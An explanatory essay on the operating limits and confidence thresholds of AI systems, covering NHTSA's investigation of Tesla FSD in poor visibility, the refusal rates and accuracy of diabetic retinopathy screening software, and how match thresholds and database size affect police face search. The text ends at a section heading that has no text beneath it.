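NHTSA opened its first investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The agency learned of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems.

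On 18 March 2026 the agency replaced this investigation with a deeper one, an engineering analysis numbered EA26002. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The number of cars covered had grown from about 2.4 million to an estimated 3,203,754, which includes every car equipped with FSD, whether or not its owner uses it. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

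NHTSA had also narrowed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024 it described a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react properly to poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. This failure is easier to prove, because nobody has to establish how well FSD should drive in fog. But this description also makes a warning the remedy, and whether a warning is enough depends on how much time it leaves the driver to react.

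In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the conditions or gave an alert too late to use. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This is consistent with the software being unable to distinguish a car obscured by fog or dust from one that may have left the road ahead.

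The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the standing order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would not have changed the other six. It could also have affected a crash without preventing it, for example by alerting the driver half a second sooner. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the update or when they had received it.

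The nine crashes cannot give a failure rate for the monitor, because crash reports include its failures but not the times it warned a driver in time. Even a monitor with an excellent record would look bad in this sample. The sample may also be missing some crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents. As with Waymo's closed lanes, estimating the rate would require the number of encounters, in this case how often cars entered fog or glare with FSD on. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help only in part.

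### How much time a warning leaves

If dust cuts the usable range of a car's cameras to 60 metres, at 65 mph (29 metres a second) an obstacle that has just come into view is about two seconds away.

Experiments on how long drivers need to take back control offer a comparison for the two-second figure. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, though results varied widely. Drivers took longer when they held a phone or were looking away from the road, and were quicker when the situation was urgent. Many of the studies used simulators, where drivers know to expect something. The measure also usually stops when the driver first steers or brakes, so it leaves out the time needed to bring the car under full control.

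A car braking firmly from 65 mph on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 60 metres to stop. That uses all of the visible road, even with no reaction time. The table shows the highest speed from which a car can stop within 60 metres, for three delays before the brakes come on.

| Delay before braking | What the delay represents | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | The software sees the obstacle and brakes by itself | 57 mph |
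| 1.5 seconds | A driver who is watching the road sees it and brakes | 45 mph |
| 3.2 seconds | The car takes 0.5 seconds to raise an alert, then the driver needs 2.7 seconds | 32 mph |

An alert cannot make 65 mph safe in such dust. Either the system or a person has to slow the car before the obstacle comes into view.

The driver has more time when the obstacle is moving. Behind a lorry doing 30 mph, the Tesla closes at only 35 mph, or 15.6 metres a second. Braking to the lorry's speed uses about 17 metres of the gap, which leaves 43 metres, or 2.7 seconds, before braking must start. The average driver would just have time to take over if the alert came the instant the lorry became visible. If the software took one second to decide whether the picture shows dust, the gap would shrink by 16 metres and the average driver would hit the lorry.

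A monitor can gain most of its warning time by detecting poor visibility before the car reaches it. At 65 mph, a camera that detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead gives nearly seven seconds' notice. Glare often gives less, because a car can crest a hill straight into a low sun. But the sun's position can be calculated, so software that has the car's heading and the slope of the road ahead could in principle predict the glare.

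All of this assumes a driver who has stopped paying close attention. A driver who is supervising, as Tesla requires, sees the fog without an alert and may already have slowed down. But that driver cannot tell how far the car's cameras can see, and FSD may steer just as smoothly with 60 metres of visibility as with 200. In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

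Tesla monitors the driver's attention with a camera in the cabin. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low and in front of them, so in glare the car may be unable to detect either the road or the driver's eyes, and two safeguards that seem independent may fail together.

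### The contents of a visibility limit

NHTSA's information request, sent on 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. Several of them together specify, in effect, what Tesla would have to know to state a visibility limit. The agency asks for performance figures that would "illustrate the system's operating envelope".

The agency's definition of poor visibility covers only circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as light sources or airborne particles that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, since wipers and headlights can deal with them, and a camera can adjust its exposure to some bright lights. The limit therefore depends on what the camera can make out, so worn wipers can put a car outside it in the same drizzle that good wipers would handle. A weather report can't establish whether a car is within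 this limit, so the car has to measure visibility itself.

| What NHTSA asks Tesla to state | What the answer would settle |
|---|---|
| Conditions that may reduce the system's ability to detect and plan a path | Where the limit lies |
| Conditions that it recognises but drives on in | Which kinds of poor visibility Tesla considers acceptable |
| Conditions that it recognises and in which it hands over to the driver, by severity | When the system abstains |
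| Conditions that it cannot recognise | Where the driver has no protection except his or her own eyes |
| Time from the first view of the obscurity to recognition, to the alert and to disengagement | Whether a driver can react in time |
| Confidence value that triggers each alert | How sure the software must be before it warns |
| Greatest distance for detecting and for classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | A safe speed for each condition |
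| Steering or braking that the car performs at or before disengagement | Whether the car helps during the handover |

The agency measures time from when the obscurity "first comes into view", not from when the cameras fail, so a system gets credit for seeing a fog bank early. It also separates detection from classification, because a car may detect something on the road well before it can distinguish a pedestrian from a plastic bag, and the right response differs. The braking calculation above depends on detection distance. If FSD could detect a stopped car at 60 metres in fog and the car braked by itself after half a second, its speed limit in that fog would be 57 mph, which a programmer could write into the software.

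The hardest item in the table is the list of conditions that the system cannot recognise, because by definition the system has no record of them. Tesla could find them only by comparing the cameras with something else, such as radar on a test car, a track with measured fog, or actual crashes. A carmaker that had never made such comparisons could truthfully say that it knew of no such conditions.

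Setting the confidence threshold involves a choice between false alarms and missed cases, which the section on police face search discusses. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the threshold and for a list of every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility. Drivers will complain if their cars brake for shadows, and a developer who responds by raising the threshold will get fewer complaints but later warnings.

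The form of an alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. In the meta-analysis of takeover times, drivers responded faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. A driver looking at a phone will not notice a yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have removed the chime because people learn to ignore one that sounds too often. Measurements are needed to determine which effect is larger.

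The agency also wants all of Tesla's other communications to customers about FSD's limits in poor visibility, and any research into whether customers understand them. It asks which hand positions and activities are acceptable while FSD is on, and for the reaction-time data behind the answer. Drivers are told to stay ready to intervene, but without such data it is unclear how ready someone holding a cup of coffee is.

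### What Tesla tells the public

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks Tesla whether each one matches how the company designed the system to work and how it has performed in testing or on the road. When somebody posted a video and wrote that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video of the system driving in very poor visibility. In another post, the company wrote that FSD is not limited to "select highways or specific conditions".

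The claim that FSD can operate in a whiteout may be literally true, in the sense that it will steer the car, and a video can prove that. But if the system crashed on one whiteout drive in fifty, 49 out of 50 videos would still show a drive that went well. Without a crash rate, nobody can tell whether whiteouts are within FSD's operating envelope.

A statement that covers "all conditions" also contradicts the premise of Tesla's own monitor. Tesla fits its cars with software to detect when camera visibility is too poor, so it must believe that such conditions exist.

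In one post, Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Large amounts of driving data help with scenes that are rare but visible, such as a sofa on the motorway. They help much less with fog, because a model cannot recover information that the image does not contain. The mileage is also evidence of exposure, but it does not establish that FSD reacts safely.

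These statements reflect a disagreement between Tesla and the regulator about how much attention FSD needs. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about a feature that would suggest FSD to drivers whom the car presumed to be drowsy. Topka (2025) objected that the owner's manual requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, and asked whether Tesla still stood by this. Drowsy drivers are the least able to supervise FSD, but they are also dangerous without it, and some might be safer with it. That may well be true in good visibility, but the argument fails in fog, where the system depends on a driver it has just flagged as drowsy.

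On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part.

### The case for cameras alone

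Musk has defended the removal of radar by arguing that it lowered the quality of the combined signal and that humans drive with their eyes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes and disputes both arguments.

The first point has some merit. The radar in ordinary cars of that period was coarse and gave little information about height, so a bridge over the road could produce an echo much like that of a stopped lorry. If the software acted on such echoes, the car braked for bridges, but if it discounted them, radar added little when the camera had missed something. The cars in the Williston and Delray Beach crashes both had radar, and both drove into the side of a lorry.

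A sensor that is too crude to drive by can still be useful for checking another. When the radar reports a solid object 70 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty road, the software may be unable to tell which is right, but the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, which is a reason to slow down and alert the driver. Software that uses only cameras never receives this signal. False radar echoes would cause some needless alerts, so the benefit depends on how often the two sensors disagree on a clear day, which Tesla would be well placed to know.

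People also drive by sight, and careful drivers slow down in fog. They notice when they can no longer see the next lamp post, and they squint, lower the sun visor, or pull off the road. People who fail to adjust also crash. The comparison supports a camera-based car that judges how well it can see and adjusts its speed as a careful person would. NHTSA's doubts concern the car's ability to make that judgment.

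On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation glare causes, according to NHTSA's notice closing its first investigation. The general idea is to give the software the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, because processing can flatten differences in brightness that the sensor picked up. This could help the software detect a pedestrian who appears beside the sun in the frame. It cannot help where light has overwhelmed the sensor, and it would do little in thick fog or dust, where too little light from the object reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked which cars have the capability, what the test results were, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

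NHTSA has also asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company supplied during the first investigation. The agency calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the emails, test records and safety assessments connected with it. The title alone is weak evidence, and the document may be narrower in scope than it implies. If the document shows that Tesla's engineers knew of conditions in which radar had detected what cameras missed, then the company knew of an unwritten limit when it removed the radar.

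### Answers due in August and September 2026

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and the agency agreed the next day to move their deadline to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The postponed answers include the details of each crash, the alerts and their thresholds, the photon-counting tests, the changes made to reduce needless braking, and the papers behind "Radar Saves Us". Answers about the conditions the system can and cannot recognise, and about its detection distances in fog and glare, were still due on 12 August.

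Little can be inferred from a prompt answer, because the agency had allowed Tesla to replace the distances with comparable test data or, failing that, a reasoned description of how performance should differ from clear conditions. The answer could therefore be a full set of measurements or a few paragraphs of expectation. Digital Trends' October 2026 chronology records no recall over visibility, and the latest step it lists for this investigation is the upgrade in March.

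Drivers may never see the answers. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive material confidential, and it has done so before. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported 55 documents on the agency's page for the investigation, nearly all of them fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction. A detection distance in fog would help the agency's engineers decide whether to seek a recall, but drivers could not use it unless Tesla published it or built it into the car.

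## Eye-screening AI that refuses poor images

Programs that screen for diabetic eye disease test the quality of each photograph and give no diagnosis if the quality is too poor. This operating boundary is explicit, and software enforces it for every patient. A clinic has time for the test because the patient can sit still for another picture, whereas a car that meets fog has only a few seconds to detect that its cameras cannot see. Patients whose photographs fail the test leave without an answer and have to get one somewhere else.

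Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, which is a strong reason to photograph the retina at the family doctor's office and have a program read the image.

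### The test before the diagnosis

IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx, needs two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. An image-quality algorithm checks focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the pictures show the right part of the retina. If they fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If they pass, a diagnostic algorithm looks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines these into a single result for the patient, either "more than mild" retinopathy detected or not detected.

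The bulges, called microaneurysms, appear as small red dots that a little blur hides. "Not detected" on a blurred picture is therefore as ambiguous as "no vehicle ahead" in fog, but the clinic can take a better picture.

### What the IDx-DR trial counted

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. When the software refused a set of images, they tried again, up to three attempts. If all three failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had up to three more attempts.

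A certified photographer then photographed the same patients with a different camera, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also took a cross-sectional scan. Three expert readers graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's result. IDx funded the trial, but a contractor blocked the company's access to the software and the results until the data were final.

Of the 852 patients with an expert grade, the software graded 819 (96.1%) and refused 33. Among those it graded, it caught 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The headline figures are 87.2% and 90.7% because they come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrected for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients midway. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

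These accuracy figures leave out the 33 refused patients, ten of whom had the disease. If the ten count as misses, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83.2%, which is below the target. Refused patients are supposed to see an eye specialist, so the ten could instead count as referrals, which would make sensitivity 183 out of 208, or 88.0%. But the 23 refused patients without the disease would then count as needless referrals, and specificity would drop to 86.3%. The paper gives a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but that calculation concerns 40 other patients, who had no expert grade.

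With so few refusals, the choice changes sensitivity by only five percentage points. Staff had to work to keep refusals low. The system accepted images from about 65% of patients on the first attempt, and nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops.

The quality test also can't detect disease that lies outside the picture. An almost identical version of the software reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study, where experts graded the same pictures as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because experts there graded wider photographs.

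### The limits on the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first AI system that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision, which limits the product to adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics may use only the Topcon NW400 camera and submit only sharp colour photographs of the two required areas. The software does not screen for glaucoma, other eye diseases or diabetes itself.

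The FDA's description mentions an automatic check only for the limits on the photographs. The other limits depend on clinic staff knowing the patient's history and the label. A sharp photograph of an eye with glaucoma will pass the quality test, and in the trial the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of those six had glaucoma.

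According to the label, if the software gives no result even with widened pupils, the patient "may have vision threatening diabetic retinopathy" or another problem such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. The FDA therefore treats a refusal as a reason for referral, and the safety of the quality test depends on the patient going to that appointment.

### Refusals in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Its health ministry aims to screen the eyes of 60% of these patients each year. Nurses photograph their eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who can take ten weeks to respond. Google built an AI system that could return a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system at 11 clinics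 and interviewed them. They found that busy, poorly equipped clinics had trouble taking pictures that met the model's quality threshold.

The system refused more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting.

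Patients whose pictures failed had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a refused picture showed a healthy eye and the trip was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures. Editing is worrying because brightening a dark photograph may get it past the test without restoring the missing detail. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day when people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

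Screening 60% of 4.5 million people nationwide would mean 2.7 million patients a year. If the system refused a fifth of patients, and not just a fifth of images, about 540,000 people would need another appointment. Each of 200 retina specialists would then see 2,700 of them a year, or about 11 every working day, in addition to the patients in whom the system found disease.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger Thai study, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites to measure the system's accuracy. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was about 95% for both. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, but this includes referrals for disease and poor eyesight as well as for ungradable images,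 so it is not the refusal rate. The study also excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, who are the hardest cases for such a system.

Yuan and Lee (2022) commented on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. They called several of the supposed benefits "implied but unproven", including the hope that patients who get instant results are more likely to follow through on a referral. They added that specialist care might not be available to patients the system refers. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

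### A German hospital without drops or second attempts

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent detailed figures on refusals, from 875 inpatients examined with the software at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. The study was meant to imitate a busy practice with no eye doctor present, so the staff did not widen pupils and could not retake a set of pictures after submitting it. The software graded 63.4% of the patients and refused 26.1%. The staff could not get a full set of pictures for the remaining 10.5%.

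The American staff succeeded with only about 65% of patients on their first attempt, close to the 63% in Karlsburg. The patients differed, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the American trial's 96% came from the retries and the drops. The drops take up to half an hour to work and in rare cases can set off acute glaucoma. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people.

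The refusal rate also depended on who took the pictures. On a medical student's first day, the software refused 46.9% of the patients. By the fourth day it refused none, but after a 196-day break the rate rose to 18.8%. One nurse failed to get pictures from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%.

Patients with severe retinopathy were more likely to go ungraded. Staff could not get a usable set of images from 37% of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. If these failures count as misses, the software caught at most 63% of that group, however well it read the images it received. Its published sensitivity for severe disease, 94.4%, covers only graded patients. Cataracts, small pupils and age were also associated with failure. The study did not separate the effects of these factors, so severe retinopathy itself may not have caused the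 poor images.

The software's quality test mostly matched ophthalmologists' judgments. They could grade only about 5% of the pictures it had refused, and they rejected 2.8% of those it had accepted. Most refusals were therefore due to poor pictures rather than an overcautious threshold.

### Coverage and risk

Researchers call a system that may decline to answer a selective predictor, and they describe it with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers. Risk is the error rate on those answers:

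coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

In the American trial, the software graded 819 patients, a coverage of 96.1%. It made 25 misses and 65 false alarms, so its risk was 90 ÷ 819, or 11.0%. If the hardest cases are the ones refused, a stricter refusal rule lowers both coverage and risk, so a developer can report a lower error rate without improving the diagnosis.

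Imagine a clinic that screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. The numbers are invented:

- 700 patients have clear pictures, and 100 of them are diseased. The software catches 95 and raises 30 false alarms.
- 200 have middling pictures, and 60 of them are diseased. If the software grades these pictures, it catches 48 and raises 21 false alarms.
- 100 have poor pictures, and 40 of them are diseased. The software always refuses these.

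A lenient rule grades the middling pictures and a strict rule refuses them.

| | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Risk | 68 of 900 (7.6%) | 35 of 700 (5.0%) |
| Diseased patients refused | 40 | 100 |
| Sensitivity among graded patients | 143 of 160 (89.4%) | 95 of 100 (95.0%) |
| Sensitivity, refusals as misses | 143 of 200 (71.5%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Sensitivity, refusals as referrals | 183 of 200 (91.5%) | 195 of 200 (97.5%) |
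| Patients sent to a specialist | 294 | 425 |

The strict rule looks better among graded patients. It is also better overall if every refused patient sees a specialist, but much worse if none do.

### Is refusing always safer?

One way of counting assumes that all refused patients get an examination and the other assumes that none do, but the actual share is normally in between. In the example, the two rules differ only in the 60 diseased patients with middling pictures, of whom the software would catch 48, or 80%. If everyone with a positive result goes to the specialist, refusing these 60 patients finds more disease only if more than 80% of them go too.

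Some people with a positive result also miss their examination. If only 70% of them attend, the software's 48 detections lead to about 34 examinations, and refusing is better once more than 56% of refused patients attend. If refused patients attend as often as those with a positive result, refusing always finds more disease. But there is reason to expect them to attend less often, since being told that your eye is damaged is a stronger reason to take a day off work than being told that the picture was blurred.

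Another advantage of the strict rule is that a refused patient knows the question is still open, whereas a diseased patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home reassured. The disadvantage is extra visits. If everyone referred attends, the strict rule sends 131 more people to a specialist and finds 12 more cases, or about 11 extra appointments for each extra case. That may be acceptable in a city with plenty of eye doctors, but where there are too few, those appointments may displace patients in whom the software has already found disease.

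*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people in the country's screening programme whose first pictures were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% again had ungradable pictures. Counting every refusal as a case of disease would therefore greatly overstate how many patients have it. Repeat photography does not help people whose pictures keep failing. When photographs fail in the Scottish programme, staff examine the eye directly with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright narrow beam.

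Some patients referred because of an ungradable photograph benefit from the visit even if they have no retinopathy. Dense cataracts often make retinal photographs ungradable, as *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* points out, and an eye clinic can treat the cataract. The study therefore included ungradable photographs in its accuracy figures.

A developer could also let the program report disease that it finds in a poor picture and refuse only to clear the patient. Poor quality mainly undermines a negative result, because blur hides disease more often than it makes a healthy eye look diseased. A large haemorrhage that is plain in one half of a picture is still there if shadow covers the other half. Reporting it would give the patient a better reason to see a specialist than a refusal would. Dirt on the lens can look like a lesion, so the developer would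 first have to measure the false alarms on poor pictures.

After the Thai fieldwork, Google's team also considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases or adjusting the model to cope with imperfect pictures, according to MIT Technology Review. Either change would raise coverage, and its risk would need testing on pictures from the Thai clinics.

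## Police face search and the choice of match threshold

Police use face search to identify unknown people in photographs. A program compares a picture with every face in a database and returns those that score above a match threshold, a type of confidence threshold (see the opening section). Unlike the eye-screening software, which rejects pictures of poor quality, a face search usually relies on the score alone. What a given score means depends on the database, the picture and the person in it.

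### From a photograph to a score

The program first finds the face in the picture and straightens it, using points such as the eyes. A neural network then turns the face into a list of several hundred numbers called a template. Developers train the network on examples, adjusting its many internal numbers until two pictures of one person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The program compares the templates rather than the pictures, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*.

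A common way to compare two templates is to multiply them number by number and add up the products. Suppose templates had only three numbers, scaled so that a template compared with itself scores 1. The picture from the crime scene gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). One stored face has (0.8, 0.6, 0), so its score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another has (0, 0.6, 0.8) and scores 0.48. The program scores every stored face this way, sorts the scores and shows the operator the highest ones. The operator's organisation can limit the length of this list and set a threshold, so that the program leaves out faces that score below it.

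A score of 0.96 measures how similar two lists of numbers are, not a 96% chance that the two pictures show the same person, and two different people can also score high. When the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the police's software in 2025, its volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person typically do.

The chance that a match is right also depends on facts outside the pictures, especially on how likely the person is to be in the database. Suppose that at a given threshold a program finds 99% of the people who are in the database and wrongly returns somebody for 2.7% of those who are not. If 500 of 1,000 suspects are in the database, the program returns about 495 lists that include the right person and 14 that don't, so 97% of its lists include the right person. If only 50 are in the database, the same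 program at the same threshold returns about 50 lists that include the right person and 26 that don't, and the figure drops to 66%.

Match scores are often misread as probabilities. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against careless use of face recognition, complained in 2026 that officers were treating results as evidence "rather than a probability score". The complaint is justified, but the score isn't a probability.

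### Error rates and the size of the database

Engineers measure a face search with two rates:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that nevertheless return somebody.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in the database that fail to return them.

Raising the match threshold lowers the rate of false matches but raises the rate of missed matches. Choosing a threshold is similar to choosing between the lenient and strict rules in eye screening.

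Both are rates per search. A separate quantity, the false match rate, is the chance that a single comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. If the false match rate is *f*, the database holds *N* faces and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Suppose *f*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in ten million. A search of 10,000 faces then gives at least one false match about 0.1% of the time, and a search of 10 million faces does so about 63% of the time. At the same threshold, a match that deserves some trust in the smaller search therefore deserves very little in the larger one. To bring the larger search back to 0.1%, the police would need a threshold strict enough to give one false match in ten billion comparisons, and it would miss more of the people they are looking for.

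Real comparisons aren't independent. Some faces resemble many others, and a database may hold several pictures of the same person. The average number of false matches per search stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer searches, so the formula overstates the share of searches that return a false match. It is still a good approximation for small databases. In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's live face recognition software, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. According to *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, the false positive rate was 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 faces on the watchlist and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000.

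### Amazon Rekognition and the members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was selling to US police. It built a database of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for the 535 members of Congress, using Amazon's default match threshold of 80%. Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that 28 members matched a picture of somebody else. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

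Amazon answered that 80% was the wrong setting. A spokesperson recommended at least 95% for police work, and Matt Wood of Amazon's cloud business soon recommended 99% in a blog post, *Thoughts on Machine Learning Accuracy* (2018). Wood described a test with more than 850,000 faces in which the 99% setting gave no false matches for members of Congress. He also objected that the ACLU had not published its data.

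The ACLU's test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, and the false match rate at the default setting was at least one in 480,000. At that rate, a search against 10 million faces would produce about 21 false matches.

Amazon was right that a threshold should suit its use, and the ACLU's result does not show how Rekognition performs at 99%. But the default was 80%, and the percent sign made it easy to mistake a similarity score for a probability. The 99% boundary was only advice, which the software did not enforce. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold at all. Wood's test also gave no figure for how many true matches a 99% threshold misses. Amazon stopped offering the service to police in 2020.

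### The UK's test of its national database

British police search a much larger collection, the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million custody pictures, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it a month, according to the *Summary* (4 December 2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. They submit pictures from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The search software comes from Cognitec.

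The Home Office published the summary together with an independent test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It took some pictures as in a custody suite and others with phones and ordinary cameras, indoors and outdoors. It then searched for the volunteers in a database of about 180,000 police custody pictures, with 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent from it for 3,914.

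Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but the program always returns somebody, even when the person is not in the database. The table shows how the results change as the threshold rises, with false positive rates in the last four columns.

| Threshold | People in the database found | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
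| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, though only 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 had higher rates than older people. The gap between Black and white women at this threshold led to headlines about a hundredfold difference. The gap is large and well established, but the ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women represents roughly one search.

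In this test, a threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, and so the differences in false positive rates between groups. But the program still found some groups more often than others. At that threshold, it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. The rate for Black men was 83%.

A false positive can harm someone whose custody picture is in the database, because the police may treat that person as a suspect. Who is wrongly listed as a candidate depends on whom the police search for as well as on the software. With equal numbers of searches from each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the false top candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men.

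The test differs from police work in image quality and database size, and both matter for the threshold. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting. The national database is about 106 times the size of the test database. At a threshold of 0.80 the test's false positive rate was 2.7%, which the formula scales up to 94% for 19 million faces. That figure is too high because the false matches cluster on particular faces. Applying the formula to the six groups separately gives an average of about 57%, though the real database has a different mix of people, with far more white men. These are rough extrapolations, but a false positive rate measured on 180,000 faces clearly does not apply to 19 million.

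### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

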